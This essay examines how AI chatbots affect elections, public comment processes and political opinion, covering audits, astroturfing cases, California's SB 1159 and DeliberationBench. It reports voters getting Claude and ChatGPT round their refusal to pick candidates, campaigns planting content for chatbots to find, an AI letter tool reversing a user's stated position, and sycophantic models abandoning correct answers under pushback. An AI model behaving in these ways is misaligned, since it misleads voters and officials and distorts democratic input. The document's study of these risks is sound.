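The plan is a sales pitch, so it shows what campaigns can buy but not whether it works. Chatbots seem fairly good at rejecting planted falsehoods. Researchers from NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked them 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots did surprisingly well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), though some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. A campaign's policy pages are a harder test because they can make a candidate look good without containing anything false.

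The method should work best on subjects about which little other information exists. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) calls these subjects data voids, and earlier work by their organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, showed that hostile groups exploit them. A local ballot measure could easily be one. Yamil Velez, who worked on the eight-week experiment, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) that current tools probably help candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. That favours groups that have press officers or can afford space on the right websites.

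In their own tests, de la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited government websites for practical questions about voting, and news outlets for disputed claims. Only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, mainly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. These results suggest that planting posts on Reddit may achieve less than Visigent promised. But the researchers did not ask chatbots to compare candidates' policies, a subject on which official sources provide less information.

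Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to plant material that misrepresents its source, such as a network of websites that pose as independent and repeat the same claims. They allow pages that openly belong to a campaign. They don't bind people who use another company's model to write deceptive material and publish it for Claude to find.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

About 25 per cent of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters. This is compatible with the tiny share of Claude conversations that ask whom to vote for, because Hickey counted people rather than conversations and included any question about a candidate.

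Companies train their chatbots not to pick candidates, but voters easily get around this. A New York Times article republished in the Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles Democrat who sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked how to vote, which Claude declined to tell her. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, including how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for Karen Bass over another Democrat, Nithya Raman. Similarly, ChatGPT named a candidate for a libertarian in Georgia once he told it to go by the candidates' voting records.

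Both voters gave the chatbot their aim and let it find the candidate who fitted. This is close to the division of labour in which citizens choose ends and experts choose means, and it may well be better than guessing. One man in Baltimore said his ballot took him an hour, down from 20 hours the time before. But matching a candidate to someone's values takes judgement, and voters would find it hard to see if the chatbot's judgement was slanted. David Rand, who used AI in the same way for a school board election, warned that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases.

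The problem extends beyond the United States. A study by the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

Chatbots can also tilt a contest unintentionally, by making mistakes that affect some voters more than others. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten American states from six chatbots. On practical questions, such as how to register or vote by post, 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55 per cent of the Spanish ones. Wrong or outdated answers made up 12 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Spanish. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. If such errors stop people voting, they will stop a larger share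 of Spanish speakers, and the causes those speakers support will lose more votes.

Another audit's results look far worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The share with at least one factual error was lower, at nearly 36 per cent. Judgements about bias or good sources are easier to dispute than judgements about a registration deadline.

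### What counts as neutral?

Before each release, Anthropic measures how evenly its models treat requests from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposite one. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. It has published the method and data so others can repeat the test. OpenAI runs its own test for political bias and says ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people.

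These tests can catch crude favouritism, but equal treatment is only one idea of neutrality. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about basic income, and nine good trials found that the payment reduced work while one found that it did not. Giving the two findings equal space would mislead the person about the evidence. On values, a balanced case for and against the payment leaves out the view that the state should guarantee everyone a job instead. And even if the chatbot covers every view at equal length, it has to put one first.

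Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that political neutrality, and therefore political bias, is not well defined. They instead measure where a model stands relative to legislators and voters. This avoids having to define neutrality but gives a company no target, because the middle of American opinion differs from the middle in Brazil or even in Massachusetts.

A more workable standard would treat facts and goals differently. The chatbot would follow the evidence on whether a payment reduces work, however one-sided that evidence is. It would also give the main reasons for and against accepting a loss of work, and leave that choice to the user. People would still argue about which reasons are the main ones.

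### What would stop a company?

The basic income experiment hinted that a company might lose some customers by tilting its chatbot, and a public scandal would presumably do more damage. But the penalty depends on who takes offence, and a powerful customer can tilt the contest too. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI that sacrifices truthfulness to "ideological agendas", and that it named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. Under such pressure, a company might correct a real bias, or it might lean towards the government's view to protect its sales.

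AI companies are also interest groups, most obviously on the regulation of AI. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, the American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and that it will be open about any change. That commitment doesn't cover how ChatGPT answers a question about whether the government should regulate OpenAI.

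The companies' safety frameworks for handling the most severe risks from their models were not designed for this problem. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* left it to OpenAI's campaigning rules, guidelines for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than the risk of a model helping someone carry out a chemical attack.

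Part of the subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. The others are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold, because the company thought the capability was too poorly understood. These frameworks all concern severe harm, and a chatbot that leaned slightly towards one side of a rent control vote would probably never reach such a threshold.

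Outside audits are a more promising check, and de la Fuente and colleagues want policymakers to encourage them. But their own audit shows how hard auditing is. They put each question to each chatbot only once, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. They also reached five of the six chatbots through interfaces for software developers, which may lack the prompts and safeguards in the apps that voters use. An auditor who tests a model this way could miss a hidden instruction in the app.

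A small lean also takes many answers to detect. If a chatbot favoured landlords in 55 of every 100 answers about rent control, an auditor would need nearly 800 answers on rent control alone to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the lean from an even split. Auditors could collect enough answers for a few important votes by repeatedly asking the public apps the same questions from accounts with different histories. They would also have to score which values each answer emphasised, because checking only the facts would have missed the chatbots' lean in the defence spending study.

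## Does persuasion change what officials decide?

A chatbot could change the minds of half a city's residents about rent control without changing anyone's rent. Voters decide ballot measures themselves, but on most other questions public opinion affects policy only if a legislator, mayor or regulator acts on it. Interest groups try to influence these officials by arguing with them directly, changing what voters think, and sending letters and comments that make voters appear to care. AI could help with all three, but most of the evidence on whether these methods work is older than today's chatbots.

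### Arguing with officials directly

Lobbying money seems to affect policy less than most people assume. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for four years. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy did not change at all. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in whether groups succeeded. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, and groups defending an existing policy only have to block a change.

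Money may still matter in ways this study could not detect, because existing policy may favour groups that won earlier contests, and the sample left out issues that nobody could afford to lobby on. But Tullock's contest model, in which a group's chance of winning equals its share of the effort, probably overstates what extra lobbying achieves in a legislature. If AI let every group in Washington write twice as many briefings, most campaigns for change would probably still fail.

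Officials respond to evidence when they hear it. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

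This is strong evidence because the researchers chose the mayors at random and measured a real policy. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few people. Teaching these mayors a better way to do something they already wanted to do is much easier than persuading a mayor who opposes rent control to support it.

An argument also has to reach the official. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly varied whether the request described the attendees as donors or only as constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when told the attendees were donors. The experiment measured access, so it cannot show whether the meetings changed any votes.

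Although AI can write a briefing for officials, it cannot get a meeting with them. Campaign chatbots have a similar problem, since they can argue well but struggle to find people to talk to. In 2023 John Nay showed that an OpenAI model could identify bills that affected a particular company and draft letters asking the sponsors to amend them, but he did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone. No published experiment appears to have used AI to lobby serving officials and then tracked their decisions.

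Experiments on ordinary citizens may not predict how officials would respond. Officials usually know more about policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive advantage over human experts was somewhat smaller among better-informed people. Officials also have advisers, party leaders and rival lobbyists who can warn them about weak arguments. But a legislator considering a technical amendment that nobody else is following may know as little about it as any voter and have no one to ask.

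Some officials ask AI for advice. In March 2025 New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Neither case shows that AI changed a decision. But when an official consults a chatbot, any slant in its answers reaches the official directly, and lobbyists compete for that kind of access. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, slanted chatbots changed the city budgets set by participants playing the mayor, but real mayors have to defend their budgets to a council and may be harder to sway.

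### When officials follow public opinion

Legislators often don't know what their voters think, and some change their votes when they find out. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a one-off tax rebate that the state's governor proposed in 2008. They randomly chose half of the 70 members of the lower house and sent them the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their district's opinion.

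The experiment shows a causal effect on a real vote, though it covers only one bill in one state. It also suggests that a change in public opinion may not affect officials until someone measures it. Most legislators rarely see a survey of their own district on a particular bill. Even if they did, a survey of 1,000 people would miss the half-point shifts that can decide a close ballot measure, because its margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

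On many issues, researchers disagree about whether ordinary people's opinions affect policy at all. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to American national policy between 1981 and 2002. They compared what became law with the views of people on middle incomes and people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and with the positions of major interest groups. Policy tended to match middle-income opinion, but the match almost disappeared once they accounted for the views of the rich and the interest groups.

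Omar Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's statistical model would tend to underestimate ordinary citizens' influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. Gilens and Page can reply that people who get what they want because the rich want it too have no power of their own.

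The data are observational, so they cannot settle how much middle-income voters' opinions influence policy. If Gilens and Page are right, an AI campaign that persuades these voters will achieve little in Congress unless richer people or organised groups are also persuaded. It could achieve more if their critics are right. The dispute matters less for ballot measures, which voters decide directly.

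Politicians also form impressions of public opinion from the people who contact them. Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed American state politicians and found that those in both parties thought their voters were more conservative than they really were. Broockman and Skovron suspected this was partly because conservatives contacted politicians more often. If so, a group can change what a politician believes about the public without persuading any voters.

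### Letters, emails and apparent support

Messages from real constituents can change votes. In 2006, two public health groups in New Hampshire let the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomise part of their campaign for smoke-free workplaces, so that supporters emailed only some state legislators. Bergan (2009) estimated that the emails raised support on a key vote by about 20 percentage points, although the estimate was imprecise. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) found that phone calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points.

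Both effects are large and come from randomised experiments on real votes. But the bills got little attention compared with a national tax or abortion law, and state legislators receive far less mail than members of Congress. New Hampshire legislators are nearly unpaid and have no personal staff, so they probably read the emails themselves.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators to test whether legislators would notice if a machine wrote to them. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. GPT-3 is several generations out of date, so a current model would presumably do at least as well. A reply shows that an office thought an email was worth answering,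 but the researchers did not measure how legislators voted.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an even older model, GPT-2, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, and submitted them through a federal agency's website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the agency received. In a separate test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell his comments from genuine ones. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments.

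Genuine letters can change votes, and officials cannot reliably recognise machine-written ones. AI could therefore make astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary citizens) cheaper and more effective. No experiment has tested the whole sequence from a fake letter to a changed vote, and deceiving legislators to run one would be hard to justify. The evidence comes instead from real campaigns, where it is much harder to establish what caused a decision.

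### The Southern California heater rules

The best-known recent case concerns gas heaters and the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed charging manufacturers a fee on each gas furnace or water heater and setting sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. The rules would not have banned gas heaters, but opponents, including the local gas utility, called them a ban, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026).

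In June 2025 the agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company CiviClick to run the email campaign, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the gas utility's parent company. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

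It is unclear how many of the people named on the emails had agreed to send them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of those people and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the rest from so few replies. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The five may well not be typical, since people who are surprised to learn of an email in their name have more reason to reply.

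Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several emails came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, though a service that sends messages for its users might do that innocently. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. That would mean about one email for every 25 people contacted, which is plausible for a list of people who have joined such campaigns before.

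There is also no published evidence that settles whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick advertises itself as an "AI-powered" platform, and the Los Angeles Times initially suggested that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign. Clevinger has since denied this but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial.

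People close to the events disagree about how much the emails mattered. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he had his own reputation to promote. He later told the newspaper, more modestly, that the campaign was an important part of a larger effort. He also claimed the emails had shaken the agency's staff, but the staff had recommended the rules and the board rejected them.

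Board members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the agency to court. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost. V. Manuel Perez, who voted no, also said the rules would burden homeowners and small businesses financially (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, 2025). Changing one vote would have produced a tie, and changing two would have passed the rules. The emails could therefore have been decisive without influencing many members, but there is no good evidence that they changed any votes.

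Campaigners want prosecutors to investigate. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to look into this campaign and another in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Ten people named as senders of emails against Bay Area air-quality rules had said they never sent them. No formal investigation into the heater emails had begun by mid-March, Takemura reports. The board had sent the heater rules back to a committee and had not announced when it would reconsider them.

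The story has become more definite as people have repeated it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill to stop AI from impersonating citizens, quotes the bill's author as saying that AI generated at least 20,000 of the comments. A coalition of local governments told the committee that "many" people had disowned their emails, though the agency had found three.

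### What investigators found in the net neutrality case

In a much larger case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, asked in 2017 for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general investigated the comments for more than three years and published the findings in 2021.

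| | Net neutrality, 2017 | Heater rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | More than 22 million in total | More than 20,000 against the rules |
| Evidence of fakes | Attorney general found nearly 18 million | Three people denied sending theirs |
| Side the suspect comments supported | Both | Opponents of the rules |
| Decision | Repeal, by 3 votes to 2 | Rejection, by 7 votes to 5 |

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support repeal. The companies hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms copied or invented people's details instead. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used made-up names to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality and, like the firms, did not need a language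 model to do it.

The attorney general could demand the firms' records, but the Southern California agency could only email people, who did not have to reply. Investigators with powers like the attorney general's could probably find out whether the people named on the heater emails had agreed to send them, and whether AI had written any of the emails. They would have more trouble finding out why board members voted as they did.

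The fake comments probably didn't change the FCC's decision. Its chairman had announced the plan before most of them arrived, the vote followed party lines, and the FCC said it had relied on the substance of arguments rather than the number on each side. An agency with no firm position and little mail would be easier to influence. The heater board is closer to that, although it also had a detailed proposal and faced heavy political pressure.

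Suspicion that comments are fake doesn't necessarily stop a decision either. In March 2026 Ohio regulators refused a permit for a large solar farm even though many of the comments against it appeared to be fabricated, as Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. The regulators decided the project "fails to serve the public interest", though it met every other legal requirement. Ohio gives local governments a strong say over renewable energy, so local opposition may have been enough to block the project without any comments.

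### How agencies can protect public comments

Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Any filter strict enough to stop a well-funded campaign might also block some genuine participants.

Checking identities is the most direct way to stop someone from using another person's name. The Southern California agency is considering a secure website for comments, which could, for example, make people confirm an email address. This would deter some people, especially those less comfortable online. It could also take away commenters' anonymity. Californians can speak at local government meetings without giving their real name, which may matter to a tenant who wants to complain about a landlord. The campaign group Oakland Privacy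 told the Assembly committee that officials could not reliably separate genuine comments from fraudulent ones without invading people's privacy.

An easier check is for officials to write back. In another campaign that involved CiviClick, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. Writing back puts no burden on genuine participants, but it works only if enough people answer, and in Southern California only 3 per cent did.

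Identity checks also miss cases where the person is real but the opinion is not theirs. In August 2026, Rachel Antell tried an online tool that offered to help Californians write to the attorney general about a film studio merger. *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (Antell, 2026) describes how Antell thanked the attorney general for trying to block the merger and the tool produced a letter urging the opposite. A spokesman for the group behind the tool said that this should not have happened and that thousands of real Californians had taken part in the campaign. Antell's follow-up, *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (2026), reports that the group had since closed the tool. Asking people to approve the final text before it is sent would prevent this kind of error, provided they read it.

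Removing duplicates works well against campaigns that send the same letter thousands of times. When Ryan Singel, then a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters about net neutrality in 2018, about 800,000 unique comments remained, and 99.7 per cent of them opposed repeal. But the data scientist Jeff Kao had already found at least 1.3 million comments that followed a single template with synonyms swapped in. A language model can vary the arguments and personal details as well as the words, so software that looks for similar text will miss more of its letters.

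Deleting duplicates is also unfair to real people who sign a form letter because they have no time to write their own. An agency can avoid this by grouping identical letters, answering their argument once and recording how many people signed, though it still has to check that the signers are real.

California's SB 1159, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), specifies no penalty for breaking this ban. The law would not cover the heater emails if Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI, even if the company sent them all without permission. It would not cover the net neutrality campaigns either, for the same reason.

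The law also lets agencies check for AI with free tools that California requires large AI companies to provide. According to the Assembly committee, those tools must detect AI-made audio, images and video. An agency might use them to check a suspicious speaker on a video call, but they may not help with an email.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a real person holds the opinion, which is what matters. Someone with a disability might use AI to write a comment that expresses their own view, while a paid campaigner might type a fake one by hand. SB 1159 therefore lets people use AI for their own comments and requests, provided they send no more than an ordinary person reasonably would. That limit is vague, and the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for free speech and open government, warned the committee that the bill might deter journalists and researchers who use AI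 to request records from many agencies. It also feared that an agency could avoid answering an awkward request by declaring that an AI had sent it.

Agencies can also judge comments by their content and give little weight to their number. American federal agencies already have to consider the relevant points people raise in a rule-making consultation, but they need not follow the majority. Steven Balla and colleagues (2022) studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. This approach gives interest groups little reason to fake thousands of letters.

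But this approach favours people who can afford experts. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that federal agencies changed their rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters. The approach also suits factual questions better than contested goals. An engineer can submit data on what a heat pump costs to run, but a resident who would gladly pay more for cleaner air can offer only a preference. An agency that ignores how many people share that preference leaves out relevant information.

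AI may reduce the advantage of having experts. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds on which a neighbour could object, ranks them by strength and drafts the letter. This helps people like the couple who built it, who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a development near their home. But it also gives council officers more detailed objections to read, and developers can use AI to produce equally detailed replies. If officials rely on AI to summarise the objections and replies, a slant in that model could also influence the decision.

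An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can also ask a random sample. Even if 20,000 different residents had willingly sent the heater emails, they would make up about one in 850 of the people whose air the agency regulates. A well-run survey of 1,000 residents would have been a better guide to public opinion, and a citizens' assembly could have shown the board what residents thought after studying the costs and benefits. Neither could replace open comments, because a random sample may not include the one plumber who knows that a rule won't work in older houses.

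## Does AI persuasion leave people better informed?

A survey of residents records the opinions they hold when surveyed, including any they picked up from a chatbot the week before. The chatbot's influence is harmless if people changed their minds because it explained what a heat pump costs to run, but harmful if they changed them because of something false. A persuasion experiment would show the same effect in both cases, so researchers need another way to judge the influence. They can check whether people believe more true things afterwards, or compare the change in opinion with the change that deliberation produces.

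### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used the deliberative poll as their standard for judging chatbots' influence on opinions. They drew on four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023, in which 2,460 Americans gave their views before and after studying balanced material and discussing it. They argue that if chatbots change opinions in much the same way, that is some reason to think the influence is benign.

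The polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics. Some concerned national policy, such as a wealth tax, an end to emissions from coal, and a monthly payment of $1,000 to every adult. Half the topics concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated one topic's proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and rated them again. A random quarter of participants talked about travel instead of the proposals.

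Nobody told the models to persuade. In the policy conversations, their only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, and the opening message suggested to participants asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The results therefore describe ordinary assistants rather than a chatbot working for a campaign.

About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the national proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. Some of that movement will just be people answering a little differently the second time.

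Hewitt and colleagues then calculated the average change on each proposal and compared it with the change in the original poll. Proposals that did better in the polls tended to do better after chatbot conversations too. If there were no link, a match this close would occur about one time in 50 for the national proposals (p = 0.02) and one time in 100 for the chatbot ones (p = 0.01). The researchers found no link among people who had discussed travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a link would have been harder to detect.

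The paper shows only in charts how closely the two sets of changes track each other, which a p-value does not measure. Random error in both the polls and the experiment would make the link look weaker than it is. The link also remained when the researchers looked separately at people with different party loyalties and starting opinions.

Even if the effects of chatbot conversations and deliberation were strongly correlated, they could shift support for a proposal in opposite directions. Suppose support for three proposals changed by −1, 0 and +1 points after deliberation, and by +0.5, +1 and +1.5 after chatbot conversations. The correlation is perfect, yet the chatbots raised support for the first proposal while deliberation lowered it.

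The six models all influenced people in much the same way. They were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their effects differed noticeably on only one topic, targets for American emissions (p = 0.01). With 12 topics tested, there was about a one in nine chance of such a result by luck alone. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, but it changed their opinions about as much.

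The similarity suggests that no one company's model has an unusual slant, but the models could all share a slant that comparing them would not reveal.

### Do people believe more true things afterwards?

The optimistic case for AI persuasion is that people who are persuaded have probably also learned something. Chatbots seem to persuade largely by making factual claims, most of which are true, and many listeners knew little about the policy beforehand.

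Several experiments suggest that talking to an AI can leave people better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, in which talking to an AI strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones as much as searching the internet did. Search is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise use it. The comparison may even understate how well chatbots handle deliberate falsehoods, since they were better than search engines at not repeating foreign propaganda when NPR tested both.

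Chatbots can also correct beliefs that people already hold. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's AI Trials Observatory (November 2026), which Velez and colleagues cite. The overt conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes another experiment, in which 29 per cent of people switched from an inaccurate belief popular in their party to a more accurate one after about five minutes with ChatGPT. It made little difference whether they thought they were talking to an AI, a human expert or a layperson. Two Republican-aligned beliefs, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, did not follow this pattern.

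In these trials, the AI argues the true side, usually to people who start out wrong. *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, excluded 1,828 people who did not describe a conspiracy belief and another 96 who held one only weakly. That is a sensible way to study correction, but an interest group picks its side before it looks at the evidence, and the results change when researchers assign the AI a false position. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* found no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants rated the misleading AI as more informative than the honest one. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but a campaign could choose not to give that instruction.

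### Can people be misled by a well-informed chatbot?

Listeners do little to screen out errors. In the contest between AI and human experts, how much people felt lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a review of 24 publications in which more recent studies found that people considered AI-written text more accurate and credible.

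Access to AI can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

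Defenders of AI can reply that this test was unfair because the advice was always wrong. They can also argue that nobody can check every claim made by an advertisement or a canvasser either, and that trusting a source that is usually right will correct more false beliefs than it creates. In the 19-model project, 81 per cent of claims were more accurate than not. This is a fair defence of a general assistant answering ordinary questions, but at the same rate, an AI that makes 37 claims in one conversation gets about seven wrong, and the listener doesn't know which ones. Accuracy is also lower in the most persuasive set-ups, and may be lower on hard policy questions. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8 per cent.

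A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. The chatbot in the earlier example cites only the three studies of basic income, out of ten, that support it. The listener would do better on a quiz about those three studies, and an experiment that scored true and false beliefs would record an improvement. But the listener would also think that all the evidence supported basic income, when seven of the ten studies counted against it.

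Political advertising is already as selective as one-sided AI advocacy, and a chatbot at least lets people ask what it has left out, although a campaign can instruct it to avoid answering. But this comparison doesn't show that AI advocacy informs people. Selective facts do more damage when they come from a more persuasive source. People also expect an advertisement to be biased, whereas they may treat a chatbot as a reference book.

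Facts alone also can't settle disputes over goals, such as whether a basic income is fair to people who work. The optimist can answer that facts show people what they would have to give up to pursue their preferred goal. Someone who supported the payment because they thought nobody would work less has to decide whether they still want it if they learn that some people would. A chatbot can also explain why other people care about rewarding work, or about security, but a test of true and false beliefs doesn't measure that kind of understanding. DeliberationBench has a different limitation, because it measures support for whole policies. If support for a wealth tax rises, the benchmark can't show whether people learned how the tax would work or came to care more about inequality.

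### Does talking to a machine bring opponents closer?

The clearest difference between chatbots and deliberative polls is in how far apart people end up.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | After the deliberative polls | After talking to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on national policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

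The polls brought the parties closer on national policy, but the chatbots did not. It is less certain that the chatbots pushed people further apart, because the spread also changed somewhat among people who had discussed travel, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do. They did not test this, but it is plausible because all 15 models in the climate study reported by IBTimes UK eventually gave up correct answers when users pushed back. If chatbots do the same with opinions, they would confirm each side's existing view.

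A chatbot can bring people's political views closer together if instructed to. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two experiments at ZEW, a German economic research institute. The first asked 811 Americans how much their government should help Ukraine, on a seven-point scale, and excluded anyone who chose the midpoint. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to move each person in the treatment group towards the midpoint, using arguments the researcher had fact-checked. Although most people did not change their answer, the treatment group ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control group who had discussed Ukraine with a chatbot that supported their existing view. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 per cent, and some of the effect remained a month later.

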